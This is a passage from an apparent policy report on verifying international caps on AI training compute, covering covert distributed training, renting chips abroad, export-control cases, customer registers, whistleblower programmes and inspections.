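| 10^25 | 34 | $30.7 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The simulation allows each run about two years. Rahman derives this limit from a formula for the longest training run worth starting, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. A run that takes longer than T would be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At current growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that it would be 740 days under an agreement that slowed all three kinds of growth. An agreement that slows progress therefore makes long secret runs more worthwhile, although the verifier has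 more time to find them.

### What a scattered run is worth

The table does not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The $3.8 billion distributed run uses more raw compute than GPT-5, but it is worth only about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. That is about a third of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP given for GPT-5, and it matches Rahman's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

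Rahman's partial answer is that the quality adjustment is too harsh on models that are somewhat too small. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. That is reasonable for modest departures from the ideal, but this run would use about 51 times the ideal amount of text for a model of its size. A secret developer in 2026 could also use better methods than OpenAI had in 2023, and would probably produce a better model than the original GPT-4. Frontier developers have those methods too, so the secret developer wouldn't catch up with them by using them.

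It is also unclear where the evader would get enough training text. By the standard approximation, training the run's 180-billion-parameter model with even 10^26 FLOP would take more than 90 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Rahman assumes that the evader has enough good data and concedes that this is generous. Repeating the same data would make the model worse.

The estimates also go far beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 threshold is only about twice that, so the $1.6 million figure is fairly believable, but the 10^26 threshold is about 200 times the compute of that run. Rahman based the main efficiency losses on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Under more pessimistic assumptions, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about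 half. However, Covenant-72B performed better than the simulation originally assumed in some respects, and large laboratories such as Google's are still improving the technique.

An evader with billions of dollars could get the same amount of computation much more cheaply from a single building. By a rough calculation, about 830 H100s running there for the same two years at 40% of their rated speed would provide 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At Rahman's prices they would cost around $42 million, about a ninetieth of the price of the scattered network. They would draw roughly one megawatt, well below the level at which satellites reliably find data centres.

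Scattering chips therefore makes sense mainly for small violations, or where inspectors are likely to search the building. A medium-sized hidden site is probably the bigger problem for a verifier. The registration rule helps there, because finding 830 unregistered chips in one place proves a violation, whatever the chips were computing.

### Registries, location checks and a memory limit

Rahman rates six countermeasures against distributed training, separately for states and other evaders, and considers the burden on everyone else:

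| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
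| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. None of the six gets a high rating against a state.

A registry records who owns each chip, and every sale, move and disposal. It is especially useful against distributed training, which wastes computing power and so needs more chips. The registry could be made more reliable with a location check, in which a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance of the server. If many chips stopped replying at once, the verifier would know something was wrong.

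Most chips already in use cannot do this, and Rahman says that owners can't add the function unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Evaders could also combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same run. Related mechanisms, such as meters built into chips, are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Ansari judges that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

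Location checks also face political resistance. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had called in Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chips, citing claims that the company's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. A government that regards tracking as a security threat is unlikely to accept an American manufacturer's assurances about it, but might accept a design that its own engineers could inspect.

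The draft agreement defines a cluster only by its computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that uses them can stay under the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposes also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would remain exempt. Under this rule, the largest model that fits at one unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

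The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, has produced two different estimates of the added cost. In a May 2026 paper, Rahman estimates that the limit raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published in April ahead of the full paper, says that the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of frontier-scale models. The paper's figure is the better one to use because it applies to a specific amount of training compute.

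Neither figure applies to all three runs in the earlier table. The cheapest plans for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use exactly 1,280 gigabytes per site, so the new limit wouldn't raise their cost. MIRI's claim that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong.

MIRI also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that some of the technicians visiting them would report it. That may be true of a very large network, but Rahman's plan for 10^25 FLOP has only 34 sites, and a handful of trusted people could run the two sites needed for 10^24 FLOP. For networks this small, the best evidence is probably the purchase of the chips.

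### How little research needs

Hidden chips could also be used for research, which needs far fewer of them than training a large model does. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he did not study the question in detail.

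An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, could complete such a project, which takes 10^21 FLOP, in less than two days, or about 200 a year. If ten ideas failed for every one that worked, about 18 a year would succeed. The real number would be lower, because the AIs doing the research would need some of the same chips for inference. Nobody knows how many good ideas are left that small experiments can test.

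The other half of the innovations needed more compute. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A researcher who tests such an idea only in small experiments may discard a good method or adopt a useless one. A test run of 10^23 FLOP would take six months on the small cluster but three and a half days at the hidden site with 830 chips.

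Small clusters are enough for a steady supply of modest improvements, but advancing the frontier probably requires at least a medium-sized hidden site or access to declared chips. The verifier therefore has some chance of detecting the more dangerous work, though not through satellite images, because small and medium-sized clusters are both too small for that. An evader with a few small clusters could also publish its ideas, or give them to someone with more chips, and let others find out which ones work at scale.

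### Will chips stay detectable?

The case for compute caps assumes that computing power is easier to find than ideas or data. Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret under its draft agreement. Both claims concern operations with many thousands of chips, but proposed thresholds for registering or licensing clusters are much lower. The draft agreement sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten list two others, at about 100 and 1,000. Satellite detection becomes reliable only at 10,000.

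Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement will fail first on hidden chips. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones become more expensive as thresholds fall, but both still work because the verifier follows each chip individually. Finding a hidden cluster becomes fundamentally harder, since a smaller cluster looks more like an ordinary building. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, a verifier would only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began.

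Smuggling is a reason to doubt that tracking would work so well. Smugglers probably got hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents past American export controls in two years. An international agreement could do better, because the importing country would help with enforcement and every chip would need a declared destination. But a state that wanted to cheat would be in charge of enforcement on its own territory.

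Efficiency gains will also shrink the cluster needed for a given run. At a threefold gain per year, a run that now needs 10,000 H100-equivalents will need about 1,100 in two years, for the same length of time. A site large enough for satellites to find reliably would shrink to one that resembles a hotel. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart put the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so a site with the newest chips would need even less power. A chip registry would remain useful as clusters shrink, but it has to start before the chips disperse. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could still count the chips.

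## Compute caps: renting computing power abroad

A developer under a compute cap can rent chips in another country, which its staff use over the internet, instead of hiding its own. The data centre may be legal, declared and easy to see in satellite images, so the developer only has to hide that it is the customer.

Suppose a developer rents 3,000 extra H100s abroad for 90 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the rent would be $19.4 million, about a fifth of what the chips would cost to buy at 2025 prices. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the chips would perform 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times what the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows for a single training run. When the contract ends, the developer would have none of the rented chips for an inspector to find.

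A developer that rents chips abroad could keep the rental out of its own accounts. A foreign subsidiary could sign the contract, or a broker could rent the chips and resell the time. The developer could also split the order among providers. If each provider had to report every customer with more than 750 chips, five contracts for 600 chips each would trigger no reports.

These arrangements cost little beyond legal work and a broker's margin. Developers are more likely to be deterred by having to put their code, and often their model, on machines they don't control. A developer worried about theft will hesitate to send its best model to a small provider it barely knows.

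### Renting for training and for inference

Dividing the order does almost no harm to small experiments, because each one runs independently. Together, the five groups of 600 chips could complete about 100 experiments a day at 10^21 FLOP each. A single group could complete even a 10^24 FLOP run in 48 days. Only a much larger run would require the developer to connect the sites and accept the losses of distributed training.

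Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays a report by The Information that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K3 on capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and that its engineers improved the network between the separate data centres. Moonshot used more than one provider because no single provider had enough of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, not to stay under a limit. But the same arrangement would defeat a limit that applies to each provider separately.

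Inference is even easier to divide among providers. Moonshot reportedly advises customers who host K3, a very large model, to connect at least 64 chips. A developer could rent one such group from each of a dozen providers, and the groups would not need to exchange data. Inference matters as much as training for automated research, because the AI researchers themselves run on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot sought capacity in Europe mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters.

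### Hosts inside and outside the agreement

If the host country has joined the agreement, its data centres are declared and open to inspection. An absolute limit on training then works almost as well on rented computing power as on a developer's own, because a run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal whoever ordered it. A limit on each company's total, or on the share of its computing power that goes to research, is much weaker because the verifier has to know which company's allowance the rented hours count against, and a false customer name is enough to assign them to the wrong one. The agreement would also have to say whether the host's regulator or the developer's own regulator counts the rented hours.

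In a country outside the agreement, nobody has to admit inspectors or keep logs for them. The verifier can still examine the developer's payments, its staff and the data it gets back from abroad. Governments can also set conditions on chip exports, as the United States does.

### Chinese companies and chips in Southeast Asia

The documented cases concern American export controls, which restrict who may obtain advanced chips based on where a company is headquartered. None yet involves a cap on AI research.

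INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's findings from late 2025, that the deal covered 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems and was worth around $100 million. The chips were bought only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer.

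The largest case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which draws on Bloomberg's review of trade records. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called the allegations speculative, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Alibaba says that its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, has never diverted restricted chips, but this does not address the report that Alibaba rented them.

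In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. He said the company had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios claimed to know that Moonshot had used the chips but was less sure what for. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

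The legality of such rentals is still in dispute. An American rule of October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Companies therefore assumed that Chinese customers could rent time on chips they were barred from buying. In November 2026 BIS said that its rule had covered these rentals since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that claim. Even critics of the rentals disagreed about the law. Kratsios described Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand as a violation, while the Institute for Progress listed it as an example of legal access.

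The cases show that companies short of chips at home will rent them abroad by the thousand, and that brokers and data centres will readily serve them. They are weaker evidence about evasion, because most of these companies had little reason to hide something that looked lawful. Under a cap, they would be more careful to hide it. But if China had also signed the cap, the Chinese authorities would, at least in principle, be on the verifier's side.

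The Megaspeed investigation also suggests how quickly enforcement moves. American authorities opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and five other firms on November 23, 2026, prosecutors had still not charged Megaspeed. The investigation was mainly about whether chips went to China, which is harder to establish than who rented them, but it has been about as slow as the Super Micro case.

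### The law at the end of 2026

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and if it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

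BIS went ahead without it, issuing an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

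The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through intermediaries and applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Chip sellers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American.

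The rule has two weaknesses as a model for a compute cap. First, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, since BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed a new law. Second, the limit applies to each data centre rather than each customer. BIS adds up what all the covered companies use at one data centre, or at several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company with 600 chips at each of five unrelated data centres could therefore stay under the limit at all of them. Training one model across all five might turn them into linked data centres without any of the operators knowing, but running separate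 experiments at each would not.

The 750-chip limit is also high for a cap on research. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, and the draft agreement would require operators to register clusters about a fiftieth that size. But the limit is much stricter than one based on the share of chips rented out. Nvidia has reportedly said it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, which would still let an operator with 20,000 chips rent 10,000 to them.

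An executive order of October 2023 set more general identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers, as Ansari notes, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The new checks are tied to the chips and concern a customer's nationality. A regulator can't use them to find out how much computing power one developer rents in total.

Malaysia has required permits for moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country since July 2025, and its trade minister has told data centres to comply with the new American rule. But his ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators never had to disclose these details, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Malaysia is preparing a law that would require operators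 to report their electricity use and chip imports, though only for chips that fall under American controls. Parliament should receive the bill in 2027.

### Who is using the chips?

According to the New York Times, YTL owned the data centre building in Johor, Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran the servers, and Alibaba used the chips. YTL describes its business as colocation, which means renting out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. A colocation landlord may not know who uses those servers. An inspector walking through the halls would see thousands of chips but would not learn who was using them.

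The records that could name the customer are in different hands:

| Record | Who has it | What it can show | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmaker, customs | Who bought the chips and where they went | Who uses them |
| Contracts | Provider, customer, broker | Who reserved how many chips, and for how long | The customer behind a broker |
| Payments | Banks, both companies | Who paid, and roughly for how much | What the chips computed |
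| Logins | Provider | Which accounts connected, and from where | Who stands behind a reseller's account |
| Usage logs | Provider | Chip-hours, type of chip, network traffic | The same customer's use elsewhere |

Contracts are the most direct evidence, but their authenticity may be in doubt. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). A verifier would also want the provider's logs, since a signed contract doesn't prove that anyone used the servers.

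Large payments are harder to explain away. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. In return, Apex received a claim on some of the companies' assets. The same source calls such prepayments common in the industry. At $3 per chip-hour, $4.2 billion would rent 160,000 H100s for a year, so a payment can reveal the rough scale of a rental even if the contract is secret. The payment for the hypothetical 3,000 chips would be far less conspicuous, at about $3.9 million for each of the five providers.

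Logins and usage logs are the records most closely tied to the work itself. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and Ansari thinks this kind of monitoring could be deployed now. Logins can connect an account to a developer's offices or staff, as they did when Anthropic traced the copying of its models. Both kinds of record are useful only if the provider keeps them honestly and hands them over. Neither shows whether the work was research, so the verifier still has to classify the workload.

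Malaysia's planned disclosures of data center power use could expose a site that imported many chips but uses suspiciously little electricity, which might mean that the chips have been moved elsewhere. But the number of chips at a site is "virtually impossible" to determine from power use alone, according to a Tom's Hardware analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

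### Split rentals and split deposits

Banks have dealt with a similar trick for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers make several deposits of $9,000 instead. In response, the authorities required banks to add up each customer's cash transactions for the day and to report suspicious patterns below the limit. They also made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally.

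The last of these would be especially useful for a compute cap, because a verifier would need to show that a developer had split its rentals to avoid a report, but not what the chips had computed. The verifier would still have to prove intent, and AI companies have good reasons to use several providers, including price, reliability and, in Moonshot's case, a shortage of chips.

Banks also send their reports to one government office, which can compare a customer's deposits across banks, but cloud providers have no such office. Each of the five providers in the example could add up its own records perfectly and still see only 600 chips.

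### Shared registers

The simplest improvement doesn't require providers to share information with each other. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at a tenth of the chip time needed for 10^24 FLOP, or about 69,000 chip-hours, a customer with 600 chips would reach it in five days. To rent 3,000 chips for 90 days without triggering a warning, the developer would have to spread them over at least 94 providers.

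Many of the reports would be about innocent customers. Anyone who rents 33 H100s for 90 days would also exceed 69,000 chip-hours, and a great many start-ups and university groups rent that much. The reports would be more useful if they went into a shared register. Every month, each provider would send a single office the customer's identity, its ultimate owner and its chip-hours. The office would add up each customer's total, so it could investigate a company renting 3,000 chips without pursuing every start-up that rents 33.

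Adding up rentals by owner would work well against a company that rents openly through its own subsidiaries, but less well against brokers and nominally independent firms. The United States blacklisted a Malaysian company, MSFusion, together with Megaspeed, but MSFusion denies any shared ownership and says it has separate management. If that is true, the office keeping the count would treat the two as separate, even if they served the same customer. The office could look for other connections, such as a common source of money or heavy data traffic between the rented clusters, but it would need the power to demand bank and network records. Brokers should also have to name their customers, because otherwise the register would record only the broker.

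The register would be a valuable target for spies because it would show how much computing power every AI company uses and where. It would also contain commercial secrets. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, wants Malaysia to start with a secure and confidential reporting system. An office could limit the information it holds by collecting only names and chip-hours, and requesting contracts and other details when a total looked wrong.

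A verifier also needs to know that no provider is missing from the customer reports. The Institute for Progress wants BIS to build a chip registry from what chipmakers know about their customers. Investigators could compare that registry with the providers' reports. If a provider owned 10,000 chips and reported customers for only 6,000, it would have to explain how the other 4,000 were being used.

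Such a register could probably make large secret rentals too risky for a known developer in a country with honest banks and courts. But a state can create front companies and order its own providers to file false reports, so the register would help against a state mostly when the rented chips are in another country.

Providers in countries outside the agreement would report nothing. The American government says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. These threats matter while most data centres depend on American chips, but they would have little effect on a data centre full of Huawei chips.

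## Finding evasions through people and inspections

When meters, accounts and satellite images show no sign of evasion, a verifier can still question people and search buildings. A verifier has few other ways to find small hidden clusters, and Rahman expects one of them, monitoring internet traffic, to help very little.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on AI research. Eight are meant to find covert projects, twelve to watch declared organisations, five to check declared chips, and three to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The eight for covert projects rely mostly on people, and Scher puts whistleblowers first.

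### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower programme gives insiders a safe way to report a violation. The verifier doesn't need access to the site, but insiders must be able to reach the verifier. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such programmes could be ready in less than a year. They proposed offering asylum and setting up reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Scher also proposed extending asylum to families and adding financial rewards.

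His model for the rewards is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. If a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

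Rewards also attract a lot of useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded over $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. Awards had totaled $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Someone risking a career, or a family's safety, would want more predictable rewards.

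A programme for AI would also need a different source of money. In 2025 one SEC whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time but received nothing, because the agency had not yet collected any penalties. A state that runs a secret AI project won't pay a fine to reward the person who exposed it, so the parties to an agreement would have to set the money aside in advance. They would have to pardon participants too, since the people doing secret research usually know the most about it.

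Whistleblowing works best against a known developer with many employees in an open society. Sources disagree about how well it works against a state. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that whistleblower systems are not useful for secret government projects. It considers a demanding scheme in which everyone in a designated group regularly travels to a neutral facility, where they can report violations safely and might receive permanent sanctuary abroad. The state could still keep the secret work away from that group, choose only loyal people for it, or threaten their relatives.

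The nuclear record partly supports both views. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times photographs of its secret weapons work. They suggested that Israel had a much larger arsenal than outsiders had assumed. But by then the reactor there had been running for more than 20 years. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the article appeared, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, which may have deterred his former colleagues from speaking out.

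Iraq hid an even larger effort through most of the 1980s. Thousands of people worked on secret uranium enrichment while IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre that also housed part of the secret work. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and one of its engineers defected.

### The chance that someone reports

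If each of n insiders independently has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per person, a project of 20 people has an 18% chance of being reported in a year, and a project of 100 people has a 63% chance. The table adds two lower rates and two other project sizes. The largest size, 287, is the number of contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4, as counted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

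| People in the project | 1% per person per year | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% | 2.8% |

A rate of 1% is probably far too high for a secret state project. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, operated for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik described it to the British. Assuming only 1,000 of its tens of thousands of employees understood its purpose, that is one report in 15,000 person-years, or about 0.007% per person per year. The Soviet Union was unusually good at frightening people and keeping them inside its borders, so the rate would be higher in most countries today.

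Staff at AI companies may be more willing to speak up than Soviet microbiologists were. More than 1,000 AI company staff signed the letter Pacing the Frontier. But the leaders of a secret project would avoid hiring people who share the letter's views, and those who joined would tend to believe in the work or in the country they were working for.

Insiders' decisions to report aren't independent either, because everyone in a project was hired under the same policy and faces the same threats. Suppose that in half of all projects nobody would ever report, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting per year. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of exposing a project of 100 people within a year falls to 43%, from 63% if the decisions were independent. Waiting longer wouldn't expose the projects where nobody would ever report.

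Even if each person had a 1% chance per year of reporting a violation, reports might come too late. A project of 20 people would run for more than five years on average before the first report, and a limit that applies only in the United States can provide only about one year of delay.

### Interviews and resident auditors

In an interview programme, the verifier approaches insiders instead of waiting for them to come forward. The verifier needs a list of names, the right to question people in private, and a place where they feel safe. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. A programme for AI would be a manageable size. Twenty-five teams, each holding two interviews a day on 200 days a year, could speak to 10,000 researchers annually, a large share of those who matter to frontier research. The teams could ask each person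 about their own work and about former colleagues, which might reveal that several experts on the same subject have dropped out of contact.

Interviews work best with companies and academics, who have reason to fear the penalties for lying. They are much weaker against a state. Harack and colleagues point out that the state can keep anyone who has seen a violation away from interviewers and send loyal staff instead.

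A refusal to be interviewed in private is weak evidence of cheating. In January 2003, United Nations inspectors reported that they had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and that all of them had insisted on a government office or an official's presence. Iraq turned out to have no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction, so the 11 may have been afraid of their own government. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but an honest witness may then be too frightened to speak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests hiring citizens of third countries as interviewers, which avoids part of this problem. Polygraphs are unlikely to solve the rest. Scientists have not established that they are a reliable way to screen people, although the CIA and the NSA use them on all their staff.

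Resident auditors work inside a declared organisation full time. They need office space, access to systems and meetings, and management that doesn't punish staff for talking to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They see daily operations and can ask about anything that looks odd, which is harder for inspectors who visit by appointment.

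Resident inspectors at nuclear plants can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant, even though nobody was trying to hide a secret project from them. Inspectors who stay too long can also become too friendly with the staff, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited their time at one plant to seven years.

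Resident inspectors are harder to place in a rival state, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent. Under it, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years and checked what left its gates. An auditor of AI research would need to see much more, including code and experiments, and would still learn nothing about work in another building.

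Scher also suggests that companies submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. A competent evader would choose the signers carefully, but the main benefit is that a dishonest company would need more people to lie in writing.

### Financial and other intelligence

Intelligence gathering is the main tool against a covert state project because it doesn't require the evader's permission. It relies on cooperation from banks, chipmakers or friendly governments, or on spies and intercepted messages.

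*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data. As a precedent, it cites a bank's suspicious-activity report that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Scher would also look for chip rentals and unusual hiring. The method suits medium-sized and large violations, because a front company's $42 million purchase of 830 H100s would attract more attention than the purchase of 16 for an unregistered cluster, which would cost about $800,000 at the same price per chip.

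A verifier could also search published AI research for signs of evasion, as the IAEA routinely does with scientific literature to find undeclared nuclear work. Some offenders may publish banned results for ideological reasons. A halt in publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

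Intelligence has two weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. It can be wrong, as British and American claims about Iraq's weapons were before the 2003 invasion. And a government that learns of a violation may keep quiet because the evidence would reveal its source. Harack and colleagues therefore expect intelligence mainly to support inspections and declarations. That seems right for declared developers, but a hidden project may have no declaration to compare the intelligence with.

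### Warrants and short-notice inspections

Once a tip or a suspicious payment shows the verifier where to look, someone has to search the site. Police with a warrant can do this for companies and academics. Searches suit research cases because researchers keep notes, code and results. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants, to prevent both lax national policing and foreign overreach. However, police need some evidence before they can search, and suspects may have encrypted or deleted their files. Police also will not search thoroughly if their own government runs the project.

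Inspections of declared sites have a good record between states while relations last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could, for example, choose a missile and count its warheads. The two countries carried out 328 inspections from 2011 until March 2020, when the pandemic halted them, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors could visit only bases on an agreed list, so they couldn't have searched a suspicious warehouse elsewhere.

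The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The American rules, set out in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, show how this would work in practice:

- The United States gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
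- The owner of the site has four hours to consent after receiving notice. If the owner refuses, the government seeks a criminal warrant.
- The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors must be no more intrusive than necessary.

No state has requested a challenge inspection, according to Scher. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) discusses why the United States fired missiles at Syria instead of requesting one. States probably hesitate because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a challenge in return. The accuser may also have to expose its intelligence. Under the American rules, the notice to the site's owner includes any evidence or reasons the accuser has provided. The power to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how many.

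The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make challenge inspections harder to start. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. An AI agreement would be safer with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

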